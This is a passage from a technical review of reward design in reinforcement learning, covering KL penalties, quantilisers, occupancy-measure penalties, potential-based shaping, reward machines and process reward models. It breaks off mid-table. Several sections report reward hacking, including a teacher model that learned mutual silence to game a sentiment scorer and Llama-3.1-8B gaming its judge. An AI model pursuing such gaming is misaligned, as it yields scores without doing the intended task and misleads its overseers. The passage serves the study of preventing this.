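A penalty heavy enough to keep the loop rare leaves the clipping almost as common as before. Lowering β to reduce the clipping makes the loop dominant, because a high enough score outweighs the penalty on any behaviour whose probability isn't zero. Choosing β well requires knowing how high the worst exploit scores, and a designer who knew that could have fixed the reward instead.

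### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that uses the order of the scores but not their size. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A *q-quantiliser* works in four steps:

1. Take the distribution D over what the demonstrator might do.
2. Rank those actions by the written reward.
3. Keep the best ones, up to a total probability of q.
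4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

An action here can be a whole run. With q = 1 the quantiliser copies the demonstrator, and as q shrinks towards 0 it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the demonstrator might take.

The limit on harm follows in two lines. The actions in step 3 have a total probability of q under D, so making their probabilities sum to 1 means dividing each by q. Every other action gets 0. The quantiliser's probability Q(a) for any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

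expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × the demonstrator's expected harm

Suppose the demonstrator causes an accident with probability 0.0001. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser causes one with probability at most 0.001, and it reaches that limit only if every accident falls among the top-scoring tenth of the demonstrator's runs. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know in advance what the accident would be. An unrestricted optimiser has no such bound, and if the highest-scoring run includes an accident, the optimiser causes it every time.

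In the storeroom, a quantiliser with q = 0.9 discards every clipped delivery and raises the chance of the parcel loop from 1 in a million to at most 1.1 in a million. No row of the KL table does as well. But such a high q is enough only because clean deliveries were already common. To reach a level of performance that the demonstrator manages once in 1,000 runs, the designer needs q = 0.001, which raises the limit on harm to 1,000 times the demonstrator's own level. For the demonstrator with a 0.0001 risk of an accident, the limit would then be 0.1.

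According to MIRI, Taylor proves that quantilising is optimal among strategies that keep harm this low. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilising a model's outputs adds little optimisation for the large amount of sampling it requires, and that developers would probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. Picking from the best tenth gives about 3.3 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed to find a suitable output. A reader replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate at all, on tasks where mild filtering is enough.

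MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if the robot quantilises each of the 20 steps in a long task separately with q = 0.1, a particular harmful run can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely, so the bound excludes nothing. Quantilising whole runs avoids this, but the robot must then generate and compare many complete plans.

*Best-of-N sampling* is a common related method in which a language model writes N replies and the program returns the one with the highest score. Each possible reply has N chances to appear, so taking the best of 10 has the same tenfold limit on harm. This limit does little against common faults. If 1% of replies contain a flaw that the reward model scores highly, at least one flawed reply appears among 100 samples 63% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-N as open to gaming when the reward model is accurate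 only on typical replies, and proposes lowering the score of replies the model is uncertain about.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined a further condition for the guarantee on overall performance, which is a limit on how far the written reward can understate the value of a run. Suppose the fastest tenth of the designer's deliveries crack the parcel, a loss of 90 that the written reward omits, while the other nine tenths are handled carefully, an omitted gain of 10. The omitted effects average zero over the demonstrations, so they look harmless, but a 0.1-quantiliser that ranks runs by speed cracks every parcel. If omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only copying the demonstrator has a performance guarantee.

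Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately poor rewards. In Hopper, the reward measured how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, although the real aim was for it to stay up and travel. Quantilisers beat the reward-maximising systems on all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and on Video Pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilisers had only samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, and that the trained policies only approximated the ideal quantiliser.

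### When the base policy is a guess about the demonstrator

The KL penalty has the same problem. The designer would like to keep the robot's behaviour close to a trusted person's, but has to keep it close to that of a model trained on recordings of that person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can remove much of the protection.

Cloning makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, which stops the imitator from ruling out things the demonstrator does. Safety requires KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) to be small, so that the policy avoids things the demonstrator would never do. The first can be small while the second is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never throws a parcel, but the imitator gives throwing a 1% chance. A robot that matches the imitator exactly will throw parcels 1% of the time, so its divergence from the imitator is 0 but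 its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

A good imitator has to leave such chances open in unfamiliar situations, because it does not know what the demonstrator would do there. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Applied to the storeroom, the proof runs roughly as follows:

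1. Take any hypothesis about the designer that fits the recordings.
2. Add a clause to it: "from the first time the lights fail, do whatever earns the most reward".
3. The lights never failed during the recordings, so both versions predict the recordings equally well, however many there are.
4. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the amended versions keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
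5. Once the lights fail, the robot can therefore switch to maximising reward for good, at a one-off cost of about Δ bits of divergence.

With Δ = 20, the imitator puts about a millionth of its weight on the amended versions, and switching to them adds about 14 nats of divergence. In general, after any simple event that has never happened before, there are policies that get nearly the highest possible reward with a small total divergence from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. It doesn't depend on how well the demonstrator behaved or how long the policy runs. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply of such events shrinks extraordinarily slowly.

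To test whether something similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B was the base policy and also wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive they were. With an ordinary penalty on each *token* (a word or piece of a word), training either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never got started. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed a fixed budget, and compared budgets of 10 and 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens.

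With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence brings in a steady reward. The teacher spent much of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which silence had become the obvious continuation of the transcript and cost almost nothing. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better teacher:

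| Comparison | More optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the trained policy was probably further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. Lengthening the conversation without changing the budget left silent turns about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance about a long conversation.

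The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour having a short description, and although silence is simple, it is not simple because it earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that no real system is an ideal imitator. The experiment used a crude reward, so it does not show how often a better reward would lead to similar problems.

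Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the robot asks a person for help. It would probably ask when the lights fail, for example. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses kept, staying close to this imitator keeps the robot at least as close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues could not test the imitator because they have no practical way to compute it. They also expect it to limit how far a system can surpass people.

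### Penalising the states a policy reaches

Comparing a policy's actions with the base policy's can miss harm, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

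Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. They then prove that

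true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the base policy's, taken over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If χ² is 1 and r is 0.9, the proxy must improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If r is 0.5, it must improve by more than 0.87. The paper also shows that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

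Chi-squared also penalises rare behaviour much more than KL does. Making a one-in-a-million run certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of almost a million.

They tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes, and the unrestricted policy blocked the motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

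| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

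On insulin, the usual action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy, whereas the chi-squared occupancy penalty recovered 86% of the possible improvement. On pandemic policy, the chi-squared occupancy penalty recovered only 11%, and a KL penalty on visited states did better, scoring −10.24. In RLHF, a complete reply counts as a single action, so penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions. The last row therefore compares only chi-squared with KL, and the difference is smaller than the spread between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

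All the penalised results use the weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way, but the occupancy penalties also did well over a wider range of weights.

Sometimes no penalty weight makes the good policy rank highest. Suppose a safe policy scores 0, a good policy scores 2 at a distance of 1 from the safe one, and a gaming policy scores 10 at a distance of 3. If the penalty is the weight times the distance, the good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 2, and beats the gaming one only if it is above 4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a penalty like that of Laidlaw and colleagues in several gridworlds, and in many cases found no weight that ranked the good policy highest.

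### Tests on language models in 2026

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the KL penalty on a model, Llama-3.1-8B, that had learned to game its judge. The judge was a second language model that scored replies during training, and a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, evaluated the results. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to much the same gaming as no penalty. This agrees with a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which the penalty brought no measurable improvement on the more trustworthy reward. Heavier weights might have stopped the gaming, but they would probably have prevented most of the learning too.

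The penalty treats every departure from the base policy alike, whether it helps or harms, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In its experiments on Pythia 1B, a small language model, raising β kept the model closer to the base policy but restricted its exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak on the trusted reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. It reports better results than a KL penalty on human preferences, maths problems and tasks judged by a language model. Both papers test their own methods, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*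 notes that many earlier alternatives to the KL penalty were not used in the next generation of models.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured the drawbacks of a tight limit in training with automatically checked answers. In one experiment, training with a weak penalty reduced the share of gamed solutions among the answers the checker accepted. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the base policy's mixture of honest and gamed solutions, so it helps only when that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

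## Subgoals and partial rewards

The oldest form of decomposition splits a task into stages and rewards the completion of each one, whereas the methods so far have handled the task as a whole. Designers do this when the final reward comes too rarely to learn from. For example, a robot that starts out moving at random may never put a parcel on the right shelf, so training has no success to reinforce. But it will soon go through the right door by chance, and rewarding that stage gives training something to reinforce.

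Suppose the delivery robot has the patched reward, which gives 1 only the first time the parcel reaches the shelf on its label. That shelf is now in a second room, and the designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time the robot goes through the door into that room. Going straight to the shelf gives a total of 1.5. A robot that starts beside the door and goes back and forth through it, taking 2 steps per cycle, gets 25 in 100 steps and never delivers the parcel.

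The loop remains even with a smaller door reward. At 0.1, the best policy does deliver the parcel, because that earns 5.1 compared with 5.0 for crossing alone, but it still spends the 80 spare steps going back and forth through the door. If moving has no penalty and γ = 1, any positive door reward makes the extra crossings worthwhile.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding progress towards a goal is called *shaping*, an idea that reinforcement learning took from behavioural psychology. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with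 a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. They suggest that balancing the sizes of the rewards might fix the bicycle problem, but call this tricky in practice. In Klassen's simplified version of that problem, each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move in the right direction adds an extra 3. Moving forward and then back yields 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that circles for long enough earns more than the 100 for arriving. With an extra reward below 2, circling would lose reward, but only because each move carries a penalty here.

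### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the door, let Φ be 0 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. With γ = 1, the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for entering the second room and −0.5 for leaving it, so the loop adds nothing to its total. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets 0.495 for entering. It gets −0.5 for leaving one step later, which is −0.495 when discounted to the time of entering, so the two rewards still cancel.

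The same cancellation happens on any path. In the discounted sum of F over a run of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

The robot can choose where it finishes, though not where it starts. If the potential is still 0.5 in the second room when time runs out, a robot whose parcel belongs on a near shelf will deliver it and then walk through the door to collect 0.5. The designer prevents this by setting the potential to 0 in every state where a run ends. With γ = 1, a straight delivery to the far shelf then earns 0.5 at the door, 1 at the shelf and −0.5 at the end, for a total of 1. This is the same total as before the designer added the door reward, but the robot gets some of it earlier.

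With the potential set to 0 at the end, the rest of the proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. Shaping changes it to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions keep their order and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that the equation holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves policies that are nearly optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning can't detect these shaping terms from recordings of behaviour. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

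The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, which would leave the learner with almost nothing to work out. A designer who knew that wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate can be easy to write. In one of the tasks that Ng and colleagues used, a robot has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and each step costs 1. Their potential needs only n, the number of flags collected so far, and t, a guess at how many steps the whole task takes:

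Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

With t = 100, each new flag raises the potential by 20. The designer still rewards subgoals, but a robot can't gain extra reward by undoing and repeating one.

The gain may be smaller on real problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in learning speed. Potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their size, so the designer has less balancing to do. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the guarantee to scores for the steps of a language model's reasoning.

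The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, so it can't fix a flawed reward. If the designer had kept the first parcel rule, the parcel loop would still be the best policy under any potential. Shaping doesn't help the blue-shelf robot either, because its policy earns the same shaping rewards as the intended one in every training room.

The theorem also covers only which policies are best, and training may stop at a policy that isn't one of them. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ and giving it no extra reward. A potential is therefore a first guess at those values, which experience can correct. A bad guess may slow training or, if a robot's training time is limited,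 leave it with a worse policy.

### Solving every subtask but not the whole task

Subgoal rewards can also stay out of the total altogether. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the designer divides the task into subtasks, the system learns a policy for each, and a higher-level policy decides which one to run. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, specifies each subtask by three things:

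- a condition that tells when the subtask is over;
- the actions or smaller subtasks it may use;
- a *pseudo-reward*, which tells how desirable each possible end state is.

The system uses the pseudo-reward only while learning that subtask. The higher levels add up the original rewards, so repeating a loop to collect pseudo-reward doesn't increase their totals.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It has to fetch a passenger from one of four places and drive to another. Each action costs 1 and a delivery pays 20. The subtasks are Get and Put, and both use a smaller subtask, Navigate. MAXQ splits the value of a choice into the value of carrying out the chosen subtask and the value of finishing the parent task afterwards:

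Q(parent, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(parent, s, subtask)

If the passenger is one square away, Get is worth −2, because the move and the pick-up each have a reward of −1. Completing the task after that takes 8 more actions and earns 20, so C is 12 and the total is 10. The system learns to navigate once and uses that skill both to fetch the passenger and to deliver them. It can also ignore the destination while fetching the passenger. With simplifications like these, MAXQ learned much faster than the standard algorithm without a hierarchy.

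Learning each subtask separately has a cost, which Dietterich illustrates with a room that has two doors. A robot must leave the room and reach a goal next door, and each move costs 1. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Say the robot stands 5 steps from the upper door and 3 from the lower:

| Exit | Steps to the door | Steps from there to the goal | Value of the exit subtask, pseudo-reward 0 | Value of the exit subtask, pseudo-reward −2 or −6 |
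|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper door | 5 | 2 | −5 | −7 |
| Lower door | 3 | 6 | −3 | −9 |

With a pseudo-reward of 0 for both doors, the best way to leave the room is by the lower door. In the second subtask, the agent then takes the shortest path to the goal. It solves both subtasks perfectly, but the trip takes 9 steps instead of 7.

Dietterich calls such a policy *recursively optimal*, meaning each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy, and in this example it uses the upper door. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the global optimum. If the designer had named only the lower door as an exit, every policy that fits the hierarchy would need at least 9 steps.

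The exit subtask chooses correctly if the pseudo-reward for each door equals the value of continuing from there, as in the last column of the table. But knowing those values requires having solved the rest of the task. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed guessing the values, solving the hierarchy, correcting the guesses and repeating. Dietterich notes that this converges but may take as long as solving the task without a hierarchy. In his own experiments, he set the pseudo-reward to 0 for end states that meet the subgoal and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for the others. This worked well on his problems, though it treats all successful exits as equally good.

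The reason to accept recursive optimality is that a subtask solved without regard to its context can be reused in any context. The taxi can use the same Navigate policy with or without a passenger only because that policy does not depend on what comes next.

A badly chosen ending condition for a subtask can also cause a loop. Suppose the robot may walk back through the doors, and the designer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. This looks natural because it mirrors the definition for the first room. But from most places in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the locally best policy is to leave. The first subtask then sends the robot back in, and the cycle repeats forever. This happens even with no bonus for crossing the door and a reward of −1 for every move. The higher-level policy takes the falling total into account, but it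 can choose only between the two subtasks that produce the loop. Dietterich fixed this case by counting only the goal as success for the second room, and warned that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex problems.

### Reward machines

The door loop exists because the robot's state doesn't record whether it has been through the door before. A *reward machine* adds the missing memory by writing the stages of a task as a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of stages and rules for moving between them. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, give the standard definition. A *labelling function* reports at each step which of a list of statements are true, such as "the robot is through the door". Those reports move the machine from stage to stage, and each move can carry a reward. For the delivery robot, a machine could look like this:

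| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The robot carries the parcel through the door | Past the door | 0.5 |
| Past the door | The parcel reaches the shelf on its label | Delivered | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | 0 |

A robot that crosses back and forth with the parcel earns 0.5 only once, because no event leads back to the starting stage. The policy receives the current stage along with the state of the storeroom, so it can act differently before and after the robot goes through the door. The same format can reward events for happening in a particular order, which a reward on single states cannot do. For example, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses a machine that gives a reward of 1 only after an agent has visited a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that isn't a triangle, in that order.

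Because the order is fixed, this machine gives no reward for a direct delivery when a parcel's shelf is in the first room. The robot has to carry the parcel through the door and back before the delivery counts. The designer can add a direct route from "Start" to "Delivered", but has to think of this case first. No such machine can describe a task that requires keeping an unlimited count, because it has a finite number of stages.

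### Learning the rules from demonstrations

If writing down the stages is too hard, the designer can demonstrate them. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that follows inverse reinforcement learning but infers a different kind of goal. Instead of a reward for each state, it infers a rule that a whole run either satisfies or breaks, such as "never recharge while wet".

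Let n be the number of demonstrations, d the share of them that satisfy a candidate rule, and r the probability that a robot acting at random would satisfy it. The probability of the rule given the demonstrations is then approximately proportional to

exp( n × KL(d ‖ r) ), if d is at least r, and 0 otherwise

Here KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities d and r. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the expression reduces to (1/r)^n, so the method favours rules that are unlikely to be satisfied by luck. With five demonstrations, a rule gets a weight of 1 if every possible run satisfies it, 32 if random runs satisfy it half the time, and 100,000 if they satisfy it a tenth of the time.

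In their experiment, a robot on a coloured grid already had the rule "reach a recharging tile and never touch lava". A person wanted to add that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges, and gave five demonstrations. The program searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule. The robot can then join the two rules with "and", so that a run succeeds only if it satisfies both. Adding two numerical rewards does not ensure this, because the result depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor.

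Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a simpler version of the task that had only the lava and the recharging tiles. The inferred reward produced good behaviour on the original grid. After they removed one recharging tile, an agent maximising the same reward walked into the lava. A different discount could have prevented this, but someone would have had to notice the problem and choose the discount by hand.

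This is a single small grid, and the robot had sensors for exactly the four colours that matter. The formula's preference for strict rules is also a weakness. If the designer passes a crate on the left in all five demonstrations, out of habit, and random runs that deliver the parcel do so half the time, then "deliver the parcel and pass the crate on the left" comes out 32 times as probable as "deliver the parcel". The method can therefore turn a demonstrator's habits, which behavioural cloning would copy, into requirements. The only protection is for the designer to draw up a list of candidate rules that includes the right one and leaves out most accidental ones.

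Later work made the search more practical. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) reduced the time needed for one calculation from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) learns whole automata from expert demonstrations, though the automata are still built from a small number of statements that the designer defines in advance.

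### Stages written by language models

Language models can now write the automaton from a description in plain English. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the reward machine for each task, the code that detects its events, and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can check the result. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can apply what it learns about picking up a blue key in one task to other tasks.

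The resulting rewards made hard tasks learnable. On three puzzles with locked doors and hidden keys, the standard learning algorithm made no progress alone but reached nearly the full reward with the machine. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, although the environment rewarded only the diamond.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave open models of various sizes 1,000 tasks to test how often they write correct machines. Larger models were correct considerably more often. Writing a valid machine is a separate skill from writing the code to detect its events, and Mistral-Small was better at the former. Another language model graded the results, so the scores don't reflect errors that it tends to overlook. An event detector that looks correct may still fail under optimisation, which may lead the policy to states where the code gives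 the wrong answer.

Parac and Ardon used a stricter test, comparing machines written by the open model Gemma-4-31B with machines written by experts over 12 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. In 114 of the 120 attempts, the two machines responded identically to every possible sequence of events. The other 6 (5%) were malformed. When the model received the experts' list of statements instead of writing its own, all 120 attempts were correct. Malformed machines are fairly harmless because a program can reject them before training starts. However, each task description was only a sentence or two long and already named the stages, as in "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order".

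Detecting the events was harder. Parac and Ardon had Gemma judge from images which statements were true. Asking it about single events worked far better than asking whether the whole task was done. In one task, a simulated robot arm puts a cube in a drawer. Policies trained on Gemma's judgment of the whole task succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 87% for policies trained with a reward machine.

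But the machine's memory also stores mistakes. If the labelling function wrongly labels the parcel as on its shelf even once, the machine moves to "Delivered", gives the reward and ends the run. With a 2% chance of a false label at each step, this happens in 64% of runs that would otherwise last 50 steps. Training then reinforces whatever the robot was doing at the time.

Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. Suppose the parcel reaches its shelf on 1% of steps, the model reports this correctly 95% of the time, and it gives a false report on 2% of the other steps. After one report, the probability that the parcel has arrived is

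(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

The robot gets about a third of the reward, and later evidence can raise or lower the estimate. The calculation also uses facts about the world, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. These are the success rates on the robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Reports taken at face value | Probabilities over stages | Perfect reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
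| Close both and lock them | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

The method recovers nearly all the performance lost to false reports on three of the tasks. The exception is the only task that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model labelled least reliably. In a separate test on a simple grid, Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of the labels at random. On a task with ordering constraints, success fell from 99% to 55% when the machine treated the reports as true, and from 98% to 79% when it used probabilities over stages.

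To use the method, the designer needs to measure how often the labelling function errs by checking its reports against correct labels on a sample of runs. Those error rates may not hold if the policy finds views of the drawer during training that weren't in the sample. All the policies in these tests learned from machines written by experts, so the success rates don't reflect the 5% of attempts in which the language model wrote a malformed machine.

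## Scoring the parts: process reward models and rubrics

A reward machine only works if someone can list the stages of a task before training starts. Two correct solutions to a maths problem may share no intermediate results, so the designer can't say in advance which results deserve a reward. But a person can usually read a finished solution and point to the step where it goes wrong. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from such judgements to score each step of a solution, whatever route it takes.

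The usual alternative is an *outcome reward*, which scores only the final result. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known one, so this score is easy to compute and hard to game. However, it treats every step alike. If a 20-step solution fails because of one mistake, training also makes the 19 good steps less likely. If two mistakes cancel out, the solution gets full marks and training reinforces both.

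### Where step labels come from

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model solve primary-school word problems and asked people to check its solutions. The annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The marked step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect", even if their own arithmetic was sound, and any earlier steps were labelled "correct". After discarding unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

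Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 such labels from people for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Few developers can afford that, so many later datasets use automatic labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd, an early example, produces them. A model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it many times. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer, so if 6 of 8 succeed, the label is 0.75.

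This kind of label measures whether that particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. A false step gets a high label if the model tends to correct it, and a sound but unusual step gets a low label if the model can't continue from it.

*VersaPRM* (2025) extends step labels to subjects beyond mathematics, and its guidelines classify steps as good, OK or bad. A good step must be correct and easy to verify, but it can be part of a reasonable approach that later fails. A step that only repeats earlier information or offers encouragement, such as "Good job!", can still be OK. A solution made up entirely of true but useless remarks could therefore have no bad steps.

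### From step scores to one reward

Most PRMs are language models with a modified output. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form. For a problem x and the steps s_1 to s_t written so far, the score is

r_t = σ( f(x, s_1, …, s_t) )

where f is the network's output and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If y_t is the step's label, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, training minimises

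− y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)

This is the log loss from behavioural cloning, with the label in place of the demonstrator's action. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before scoring it. In the standard form, a step's score depends only on the problem and the text up to the end of that step, so later steps, or their absence, cannot affect it.

The designer then has to turn a list of scores into one reward. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8:

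| Rule | Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | Many steps with good scores |
| Minimum | 0.2 | No step with a bad score |
| Product | 0.13 | Good scores throughout, and few steps |
| Last step | 0.8 | A solution that looks promising at the end |

The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the labels mean. If the PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, the last score is the natural summary because it is based on the whole solution. If the PRM is trained to detect errors, the minimum makes more sense, since one error is enough to invalidate a proof. Reinforcement learning ordinarily adds up rewards, so a designer who uses a PRM with a standard algorithm gets the sum.

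### The early case for step scores

Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter language model. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer chose among them. One scorer was a PRM. The other, an *outcome-trained* scorer, also scored every step, but its training label for each step was whether the whole solution reached the right answer.

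| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
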